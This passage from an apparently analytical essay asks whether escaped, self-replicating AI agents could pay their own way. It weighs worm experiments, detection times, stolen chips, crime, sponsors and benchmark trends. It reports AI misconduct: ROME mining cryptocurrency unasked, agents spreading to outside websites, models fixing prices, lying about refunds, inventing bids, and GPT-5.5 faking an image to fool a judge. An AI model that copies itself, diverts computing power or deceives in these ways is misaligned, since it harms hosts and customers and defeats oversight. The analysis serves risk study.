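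*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) describes a prototype that comes closer to sustaining itself on its victims' computers. The prototype is a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. It used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Infected machines without such a chip sent their model calls to infected machines that had one.

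The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. After a week without human help, the worm had working copies on an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network.

Those runs didn't show the worm supporting itself on stolen chips. The researchers had only 30 chips for all their experiments, so they answered every model call from their own shared pool. In a separate test, the worm got both the model and a copy of itself running on a victim's chip in 69% of 32 attempts.

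The network was also unusually vulnerable. Every machine had at least one flaw that the researchers had planted, none had active defences, and each could reach all the others. The researchers also gave the worm tools for installing itself, because it had kept making errors when it tried. With those tools, it installed a working copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. An escaped agent would have to bring such tools with it or write its own.

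Guan and colleagues argue that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. If so, whether the number of copies grows no longer depends on money, but on whether copies find new suitable machines faster than owners remove them.

### Detection and suitable chips

Sceptics mainly reply that owners will notice stolen computing power and take it back. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which put the median time for companies to detect an intrusion at 10 days. If owners removed half of an agent's copies every 10 days, they would be removing about 7% a day. The average copy would last two weeks and would have to produce one successor in that time to keep the number of copies steady.

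Agents were much faster than that on the test machines. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, and the worm took about five days to reach half of its network. Owners of real machines could remove copies much sooner than the Mandiant figure suggests, because a chip running a language model day and night is easier to notice than a stolen password. If owners found half the copies within a day, each copy would have about a day and a half to produce a successor. An owner who finds one copy will probably search the rest of the network, and might remove every copy on it at once.

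Some intrusions have lasted much longer, though. Rzeczpospolita's *AI wymknęła się spod kontroli. Ujawniono szczegóły. W sprawie jest „polski wątek”*, a Polish article drawing on Reuters reporting, says investigators found traces of OpenAI's agents on at least 23 outside websites. OpenAI started the tests in May but realised the scale of the problem only in late July. The agents used the sites mainly to exchange messages, which takes far less computing power than running a model, so their hosts had less to notice.

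Researchers have barely tested whether an agent can keep its access when somebody is trying to remove it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says leading models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves on it and to keep their access. Palisade's newer results suggest that models have since become much better at installing copies. But Palisade stopped its longest chain of copies after the third, and nobody tried to stop the models from spreading.

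The sceptic also argues that few ordinary machines have suitable chips. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips in four years, most of them large enough for the worm's model. The chips' owners have good reason to guard them, since one H100 rents for about $71 a day. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips is probably the main obstacle to this kind of replication in the real world, though they didn't test this.

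In a study published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic looked at whether an agent could get by on much cheaper hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $10 per million tokens, a day's output would cost about 34 cents.

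An agent that slow would have trouble spreading. Guan and colleagues say the worm needed hundreds of model calls for each machine it attacked. If an attack took 300 calls with 500 output tokens each, the 15 boxes would need about four and a half days to attack one machine, not counting the time spent processing input.

In the same study, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread across all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. It was far too large to run on the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each one. The small models couldn't complete the process without its help. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Anthropic expects small models to complete it unaided by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

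Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that even then, such a population might take days to double. That might still be fast enough to outpace removal. A population that doubles every five days grows by about 15% a day, twice the 7% removal rate in the earlier example, and people probably check their televisions for intrusions less often than companies check their servers.

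### Income from crime

Crime adds to an agent's revenue but doesn't remove any of the costs in the break-even condition. It also gives victims, police and payment companies a reason to look for the agent.

The extra attention could get copies removed faster than the money from crime could replace them. In the earlier example, each copy had a surplus of $10 a day and a new copy cost $500, so the population grew by 2% a day before removals. If fraud tripled the surplus to $30, the population would grow by 6% a day before removals. But if the fraud also led hosts and police to remove 7% of the copies each day, the population would shrink.

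The total cost of cybercrime is a poor guide to what an agent could earn. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage at trillions of dollars a year, but much of that is repair bills and lost business, which no criminal receives. NotPetya, a worm that spread in 2017, caused over $10 billion in damage, according to Guan and colleagues. An agent could do great harm in this way and still not earn enough to pay for a server.

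The best-known case of an AI model trying to make money without permission involved ROME, a model trained on the Chinese company Alibaba's cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, reports that the model used some of the chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency (earning digital coins by doing computing work). It had not been asked to do this, and none of its tasks required it. The researchers describe the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

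ROME wasn't supporting itself. Alibaba was paying for the chips, and the researchers don't report that the model earned anything or spent any coins. The case shows that a model can divert computing power without being told to, which is worrying for other reasons. But an agent that already has free chips could use them to run more copies of itself, so mining makes little sense unless it needs money for something it can't take.

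The incident is mixed evidence about detection. Alibaba Cloud's firewall picked up the suspicious traffic, but the team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. The violations recurred over several training runs before the team compared the alert times with the model's logs and found the cause.

In summer 2026, the security company Symantec captured the full instructions of a criminal AI agent designed to cover its own costs. Symantec had attracted it with a fake unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the agent was meant to run on other people's AI models at their expense, steal data and install mining software. Symantec described each compromise as "capable of funding the next", according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. The agent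 could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

It is unknown whether the agent ever made enough money to cover its costs. Symantec's fake service didn't run the attacker's tools, and the company doesn't say how many victims the agent had. The service received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that total includes everyone who contacted it. The agent wasn't rogue in the sense used here, despite TechRadar's headline, because it was doing what its operators built it to do, and they presumably expected to keep the money.

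In another case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used its Claude Code agent for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign. Guan and colleagues note that people still stepped in at four to six critical decision points per campaign. The attackers were after information, so the case doesn't show whether an agent could have collected and spent money. The model is also more than a year old.

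Getting stolen money into a usable form is a separate problem, which none of the field experiments tested. An agent can pay some hosts in cryptocurrency without a bank. But most blockchains are public, so investigators could trace stolen coins much as Ling and colleagues traced the money behind millions of x402 payments. Many exchanges also require the kind of identity check that models failed in the AI Security Institute's tests.

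This part of the sceptic's reply is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on a lack of evidence, and, as with fraud, nobody can lawfully run the test with real money. A human partner could also handle the money, but would take a share of the proceeds and might be caught or turn the agent in.

### Sponsors

A sponsor can remove every cost in the break-even condition by paying the agent's bills. Several of the agents described earlier already had such sponsors, including the Polish agent, whose owner paid for its server.

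An agent could spread by finding more sponsors. People who study this possibility use the term "personality self-replicators" for agents that consist of instructions, notes and habits, and that run on whatever model is available. Someone who likes such an agent, or is persuaded by it, can copy its files and run it on their own account. The agent doesn't have to steal weights or break into anything, and whoever runs the new copy pays for it.

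The cost to each sponsor could be small. Running a leading model non-stop through a paid interface costs about $93 a day, which few people would pay for a hobby, but running it for an hour a day would cost less than $4. The people who overpaid for Earendel's prompts liked the experiment, but there is no sign that they wanted to run copies of the agent.

A population of copies can sustain itself only if each copy wins at least one new sponsor before its current one stops paying. If sponsors lost interest after 60 days on average, the population would grow when copies recruited a new sponsor every 50 days and shrink when they took 70. People might edit the copies, and some versions could turn out to be better at recruiting, though most would probably die out.

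Companies that sell access to models could also cut off many copies of an agent at once. Only a few companies sell the models best suited to long tasks, so they have a lot of control over such agents, provided they can tell them apart from ordinary customers. Open-weight models weaken that control because any company with the hardware can sell access to them, so an agent banned by one company could move to another.

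Some sponsors may not know they are paying. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), which covers the summer's incidents, quotes Anthony Aguirre describing an agent that nobody turns off because "the people who are paying just don't know that you're there". Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology. OpenAI was in roughly that position between May and late July, when it knew it was paying for its agents but didn't know how much they were doing on other people's websites.

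An agent that runs on someone's account without their knowledge would lose its funding as soon as somebody looked into the bill. A single agent costing $93 a day would add about $2,800 a month. A hobbyist would notice that immediately, but a company that spends millions on computing might not. The agent would therefore be safest with large organisations, although these are also the most likely to have security staff. Each copy it added to the same account would make it easier to notice.

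In the same article, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objects that OpenAI's agents only did what the company had trained them to do. That makes little difference to the economics, since an agent can use up somebody else's computing power whether it is following its training too far or pursuing aims of its own.

### A starting balance

A starting balance doesn't remove any costs either, but it lets an agent operate for a while without earning income. Until the money runs out, the agent can look like an ordinary paying customer, so this option probably attracts the least attention of the four. The new risk is that copies sharing the balance all stop when it runs out, and ten copies spend it ten times as fast as one.

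Somebody could also take the agent's money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) cites a case in which a user persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in November 2024. The money was a prize pool, so people had a strong incentive to try. The same sum would pay for more than 16 months of non-stop calls to Kimi K3.1 Pro at late-2026 prices.

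Agents that intend to move onto other people's computers would need much less money. Air and colleagues put the price of renting an A100, an older data-centre chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one, and it copied itself in a third of its runs. If each attempt took an hour, a working copy on a new machine would cost about $3 to $6 in rent, and $1,000 would pay for at least 500 attempts.

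That estimate applies only to machines as weak as Palisade's, and it leaves out the time the agent would spend finding such machines. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded on the open internet, the agent would have about a 40% chance of making at least one rent-free copy before its money ran out after 500 attempts. If one in a hundred succeeded, the chance would be over 99%.

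## Whether current failures will last

The sceptic's last premise is that agents will keep failing to cover their costs for as long as autonomous replication is a concern. No field experiment can settle this, because the premise concerns models that nobody has built yet. People who reject it argue that models are improving fast and that a modest improvement can push an agent past break-even, turning a steady loss into a steady profit.

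Suppose an agent costs $70 a day to run and attempts ten jobs a day, each paying $20 if the client accepts the work. Each job takes 20 steps, and a mistake in any step ruins the job. An agent that gets 94% of steps right completes about 29% of its jobs, takes in $58 a day and loses $12. With a newer model that gets 97% of steps right, it completes about 54%, takes in $109 and makes a profit of $39. If each new copy costs $500, that profit would pay for growth of almost 8% a day, before subtracting any copies that are removed. The agent's earlier accounts would have shown a loss every day, even though halving its error rate was enough to make it profitable.

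Agents could start making money without a sudden jump in ability. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) found that AI progress was mostly broad and continuous, based on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers covering more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. Gradual progress should also give some warning, since a slowly improving agent will probably make small losses before it makes a profit.

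### Time horizons and replication tests

The most cited trend is in METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Project Vend's first phase, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter 80% success rate.

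METR's tests can no longer measure the best models well. By May 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it calls values above that unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March had lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. These horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which is a low standard for a business, because a shop that gets half its orders wrong will lose its customers even if it can handle long and difficult ones.

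RepliBench, which has 20 families of tasks, comes closer to the replication scenario. In one, the agent signs up for an Amazon cloud account and has to pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to get past security measures of varying strength to copy a model's weights to a different server. The most direct task tests whether the agent can install copies of itself across a network and whether a copy can then do the same.

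The AI Security Institute tested seven models for its original 2025 results. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted. That measure suits a safety test, where one success may be enough to do harm, but it overstates how well an agent would do if it had to pay for its failed attempts. An agent that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten tries, but it would pay for about 14 attempts per success.

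Scores have risen a lot since the early models. The institute's success rates on its replication tests went from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, according to its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In Palisade's hacking tests, the share of runs ending with a working copy also rose, from 6% to 81%.

These results are strong evidence that agents are getting better at copying themselves, but much less informative about whether they can earn an income. In RepliBench's closest test of earning money, models tried to persuade simulated people to give them money, with what the AI Security Institute calls "some success". Nearly everything else in RepliBench measures skills that an agent could improve without ever finding a paying customer.

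### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 measures how much money a model has after running a vending machine for a simulated year. Each model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and handle refunds. Its score is its average final balance over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that some suppliers try to exploit the agent and that deliveries can arrive late or not at all.

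A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. If the model wrote all 100 million tokens, they would cost about $1,000 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price. The final balance may already include a charge for tokens, because *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark's design, lists a token cost among the agent's instructions.

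In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record in a simulation by turning $500 into an average balance of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so the record is about 18% of what a skilled person might achieve. Agents seem to have plenty of room to improve even in a simulation.

Scores haven't risen with every new model, though. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left the vending machine nearly empty.

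One reason Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 may be that it reasoned too much. At its maximum setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. It therefore filled its context window more often and had to condense its record of earlier events, probably losing details each time. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The choice of setting can evidently matter as much as the choice of model, and an escaped agent would have to find the right setting without help.

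Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every setting. But it was the best model in the year's main test of freelance work, so at least one of the two tests is a poor guide to other ways of earning money.

### Whether ruthless models earn more

Andon Labs found that several of the high-scoring models it tested were also dishonest. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fixed prices with competitors and lied about having paid refunds. Opus 5 made up supplier bids while setting its record, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but avoided nearly all of the other behaviour, and it earned less.

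If dishonesty caused the higher earnings, a rogue agent with no scruples would do better than the well-behaved agents in the field experiments. But most of the mistakes that Andon Labs lists for Opus 4.8, such as paying $9,000 for a worthless membership, have nothing to do with honesty, and an honest agent could have avoided them.

The link looks even weaker in results from other models. In tests by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In the Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several models compete, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing, and it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never accepted such offers.

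GPT-5.5 had also beaten the ruthless Opus 4.7 in April with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The claim comes from Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes GPT-5.5, but he was citing Andon Labs' results. A model can therefore win without ruthlessness, which may help a model that is already good at business but hasn't made a bad one succeed.

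The models' conduct in the simulation may not carry over to real businesses. Fable 5 reasoned that it could leave customers unpaid because they were "part of the simulation anyway". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. A model that cheats simulated customers might treat real ones better, which would make it harder for a rogue agent to support itself at their expense.

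### From simulated customers to real ones

Success in the simulation has not carried over to the Stockholm café, which kept losing money under both GPT-5.5, the Arena winner, and a newer OpenAI model. The San Francisco store did no better with models from the Claude family, which held the Vending-Bench record.

Vending-Bench leaves out what these businesses found hardest, which was attracting customers. Its simulated sales depend on the day, season, weather and price, so a well-stocked machine with sensible prices will have customers. It doesn't simulate people choosing to go elsewhere, as someone in Stockholm can do for lunch. The post under Luna's name says that novelty "brings people in once". Real suppliers are also less predictable than simulated ones, and the post lists vendors who stopped replying among the store's difficulties.

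High fixed costs make the comparison an imperfect test of the models. Project Vend's shop did improve, but it had a ready supply of customers in its building, much like the simulated machine. Better models may help most in businesses where they don't have to find the customers themselves.

### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index is a more realistic test than a simulation but a less realistic one than running a business. It measures whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis, to a standard a client would accept. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the freelancer delivered.

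When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase came from better elicitation, as newer agents had access to over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each draft.

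Fable 5's result is fairly solid. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that an earlier figure of 16.1% was based on 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had finished. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%. Newer models don't always score higher than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, below several older systems.

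Spending on each attempt rose along with the scores. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000, or $600 each. The table multiplies that average by each agent's success rate to estimate its earnings per attempt if clients paid the human price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest.

| Agent | Acceptable projects | Estimated pay per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $15 | $30 |
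| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

The success rate rose more than sixfold, but the estimated pay per dollar of spending limit rose only from 50 to 63 cents. Opus 4.8 looks better than Fable 5 on this measure. The Center for AI Safety set the limits so that few projects would reach them, so Fable 5 may have spent much less than $150 on average and could have made a profit. But the agents may have succeeded mostly at the cheaper projects, in which case they earned less than estimated.

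Even so, these agents come far closer to breaking even than the Polish agent did, probably mainly because they don't have to find clients. The benchmark gives them a complete brief without their having to advertise or win a bid, and Scale Labs left out projects that involve direct contact with clients. An agent supporting itself with this work would have to find clients and keep them. Because more than five in six of its projects would be unacceptable, it would soon get enough bad reviews to lose its account.

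### Why test scores may not predict earnings

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores rise on the Remote Labor Index and similar tests. They add that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs unaided.

Developers can also improve models more easily on tasks that software can check, because a model can attempt the same programming problem thousands of times in training and receive a score after each attempt. Dealing with people is harder to practice this way. Customers who leave a website don't say why, a reputation takes months to build, and swindlers try a different trick when one stops working. Developers can simulate some of this, but only as well as they understand how real people behave.

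Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the gap between professional skill and careful spending. It passed 43.4% of tasks on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work with verifiable outcomes, just behind the leader's 45.9%. Yet in BlockRun's test of how models spend money, it failed more than half of the tasks with dishonest sellers or similar traps. Someone choosing a model for its professional skills could easily pick one that loses money to dishonest sellers.

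Automatic scoring can also overstate ability. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans accepted about 6%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom whose 3D model was badly flawed. The fake is obvious to anyone who opens the 3D file, but current AI judges often can't use the software well enough to check.

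Markets change, too, and some models adapt badly. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models at selling configurable products to 24 simulated customers with hidden preferences. After about 30 rounds, half of the customers' preferences changed without notice. GPT-5.3 and Opus 4.5 had learned fastest until then, so a test that stopped at round 30 would have ranked them among the best learners. After the change, their share of sales fell by an average of 19 percentage points and didn't recover.

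### Extrapolating the shortfall

Extrapolating the trend gives an estimate of when the Polish agent would break even. It needed about 270 times its income to pay for its server, which is about eight doublings (a factor of 256). If its earnings doubled every four months, roughly as fast as AI time horizons have doubled recently, it would break even in about 32 months, or in May 2029 counting from September 2026.

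No data show that models' earnings rise with their time horizons. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no more likely to fail at projects that had taken people longer, which gives some reason to doubt the link. Time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder. If that doesn't hold for freelance work, a model with twice the horizon may earn the same, twice as much or ten times as much.

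The answer changes completely with the choice of trend:

| If income grew in line with | Time per doubling | Time to close a 270-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizons since 2024 | 89 days | 2 years |
| The institute's reading of 80% horizons | about 4 months | 2 years 8 months |
| METR's horizons since 2019 | about 6½ months | 4 years 4 months |
| Success rate on the Remote Labor Index | about 3 months | 2 years |
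| Estimated pay per dollar of spending limit on the same index | about 2 years | 16 years |

The last two rows cover the same projects and the same eight months of progress. They differ only in that one measures success alone, while the other measures it relative to the money available for each attempt. The second measure is more relevant to an agent that pays its own bills, though it depends on spending limits that the researchers chose.

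The starting point is just as uncertain, which makes the forecast unreliable. If the Polish agent had won one more bounty worth $50, its shortfall would have been about sixfold, and the four-month trend would put break-even 10 months away instead of 32.

Income depends on demand as well as ability, which the same method overlooks when applied to Andon Market. Including rent, wages and the model bill, the store's costs were nearly ten times its gross profit. If gross profit doubled every four months, it would cover those costs in about 13 months, but daily sales would have to rise from about $130 to roughly $1,250. A better model might choose better stock and stop overcharging for books, but it can't multiply the number of people walking past. x402 had the same problem, because demand there was tiny.

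The true date could still be 2029 or earlier, because an agent that learned to do something people badly want could close the gap in a week. The date also depends on running costs. If revenue doubled every four months and running costs halved every year, the 32 months would shrink to 24. If running costs doubled every year instead, the 32 months would grow to 48. Chip rents rose during 2026, so the second case is plausible for an agent that rents its own hardware.

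### Competition from lawful operators

Competition is another reason to doubt that better models would make a rogue agent profitable. Once a model can do a job well enough to sell, any lawful company can use the same model to sell the same work, and these companies will undercut one another until the price is not much above the cost of computing. A rogue agent would have the same computing costs and would also have to pay to stay hidden.

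Suppose a job takes $1.00 of computing and competition has pushed its price down to $1.05. A rogue agent spends another 20 cents per job on changing hosts, replacing banned accounts and moving its money without being traced, so it loses 15 cents on each job. If a new model halves the computing cost and the price falls to $0.55, the rogue agent's costs fall to $0.70. It still loses 15 cents per job, even though its model has improved as much as everyone else's.

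An agent with no legal identity would have to charge less than the ordinary price, because a business that buys bookkeeping or software wants someone it can hold responsible if the work is wrong. The ordinary price already leaves hardly any room for a discount.

Rogue agents may also have to compete with models better than their own. Anyone with a bank account can buy access to the leading closed models, but an agent in hiding may have to rely on open-weight ones. In the July Arena round that TechFeed describes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000, while the open-weight Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200.

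The test by Ahmed and colleagues at the payments company Visa shows how thin strong price competition can make margins. Each model competed with three simple programs that raised their prices after a sale and lowered them after a loss. The best performer, Opus 4.6, made an average of $2.39 per sale on products that cost at least $70 to supply, a margin of about 3%. Extra costs of 4% would have wiped that out. Because the researchers chose the costs and the rivals, the result doesn't show how strong price competition will be in real markets.

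In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 78% of its auctions and Opus 4.6 won 68%, but Opus 4.6 earned more because it charged more. Even Opus 4.6 made less than a third of what it could have made with full knowledge of the customers and rivals. The newer Opus 4.7 earned about half as much as Opus 4.6, roughly the same as a simple statistical program used as a baseline. Better pricing could clearly raise an agent's income, but new models haven't reliably priced better.

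The competition argument is weaker just after a new model comes out, because prices take time to fall to the cost of computing. The average Remote Labor Index project paid a person $600. If an agent could reliably do such a project at a cost of $150, it could charge $300 and make a large profit until lawful companies drove the price down. Each new generation of models will probably open up some work that still sells at human prices. A rogue agent could support itself on such work if it kept finding more before competitors arrived, although lawful companies would be looking for the same work.

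### Replies to the competition argument

People who expect agents to become self-sufficient point to falling inference costs. Qu and colleagues say these costs are dropping rapidly, although some agent software uses so many tokens that it remains expensive. Cheaper inference makes a starting balance last longer and could make sponsors more generous. Cheaper inference doesn't help much against competitors, because their costs fall too. In the example above, halving the cost of computing left the rogue agent with the same loss.

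New payment methods are a better reply, since they reduce a handicap that only the rogue agent has. Qu and colleagues mention x402 and Google's AP2. The identity checks that stopped earlier models may also get easier to pass. Some of those models tried to draw a fake identity card with basic graphics code, and the AI Security Institute expected later models to do much better because image generators had improved since the test. But banks can strengthen their checks too, and an agent that opens an account with a fake identity still has to find customers.

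A rogue agent could also turn to crime, such as running scams, where lawful companies wouldn't compete with it and prices needn't fall to the cost of computing. But criminals can use the same models, as the agent that Symantec caught shows, and they have more experience of moving stolen money. They also have to pay to stay hidden, so a rogue agent would at least compete with them on more equal terms than with lawful companies. This reply is the hardest to judge because almost all the evidence comes from lawful work.

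Finally, a rogue agent has no owner to pay and can accept any price that covers its costs, while a company must also cover salaries and taxes and give its investors a return. If a lawful company needed $1.30 for the job that costs the rogue agent $1.20, the agent could undercut it. That might be enough for the agent to survive, but working at cost would leave no surplus to pay for copies. To multiply, the agent would have to keep its costs well below its competitors', and they could respond by cutting staff and letting their own agents do more.

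Competition is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a population of rogue agents could grow than to doubt that a single agent could cover its own costs. It also matters only for agents that sell something, so an agent that runs on stolen computing power need not depend on the price of services such as bookkeeping.

### What each side expects next

The trend argument implies that losses will shrink quickly with the next generation of models, in the field as well as in tests. If the success rate on the Remote Labor Index kept doubling every three months, it would pass 60% by about January 2027. Agents like the Polish one should start earning tens of dollars a month, then hundreds. Andon Market needed only to double its gross profit to pay its model bill. If the trend argument is right, a successor running on a newer model should do that within months, even if it still can't pay the rent.

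Sceptics who attribute agents' low earnings to a lack of customers expect benchmark scores to rise while earnings stay low. In their view, a new record on Vending-Bench will do little to bring more customers to an AI-run café. They expect agents that already have customers to improve, but those that have to find their own to keep earning almost nothing.

Even if the competition argument is right, some agents would make good money for a short time from a newly automated kind of work, and their owners would publicise it. The price of that work would then fall as more companies offered it, and the agents without a reputation or a legal identity would be the first to lose money. So a profitable month would be weak evidence against the argument, much weaker than a profitable year in the same line of work.

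The most useful evidence could come from ordinary online agents with public wallets, full records of their model bills, and no owners adding money or attracting attention to them. If several such agents, chosen before anyone knew their results, covered all their costs for six months, it would be hard to argue that agents can't find customers. If a new generation of models doubled its scores on paid remote work and the same agents still earned a few dollars a month, the 32-month forecast would look much too short.
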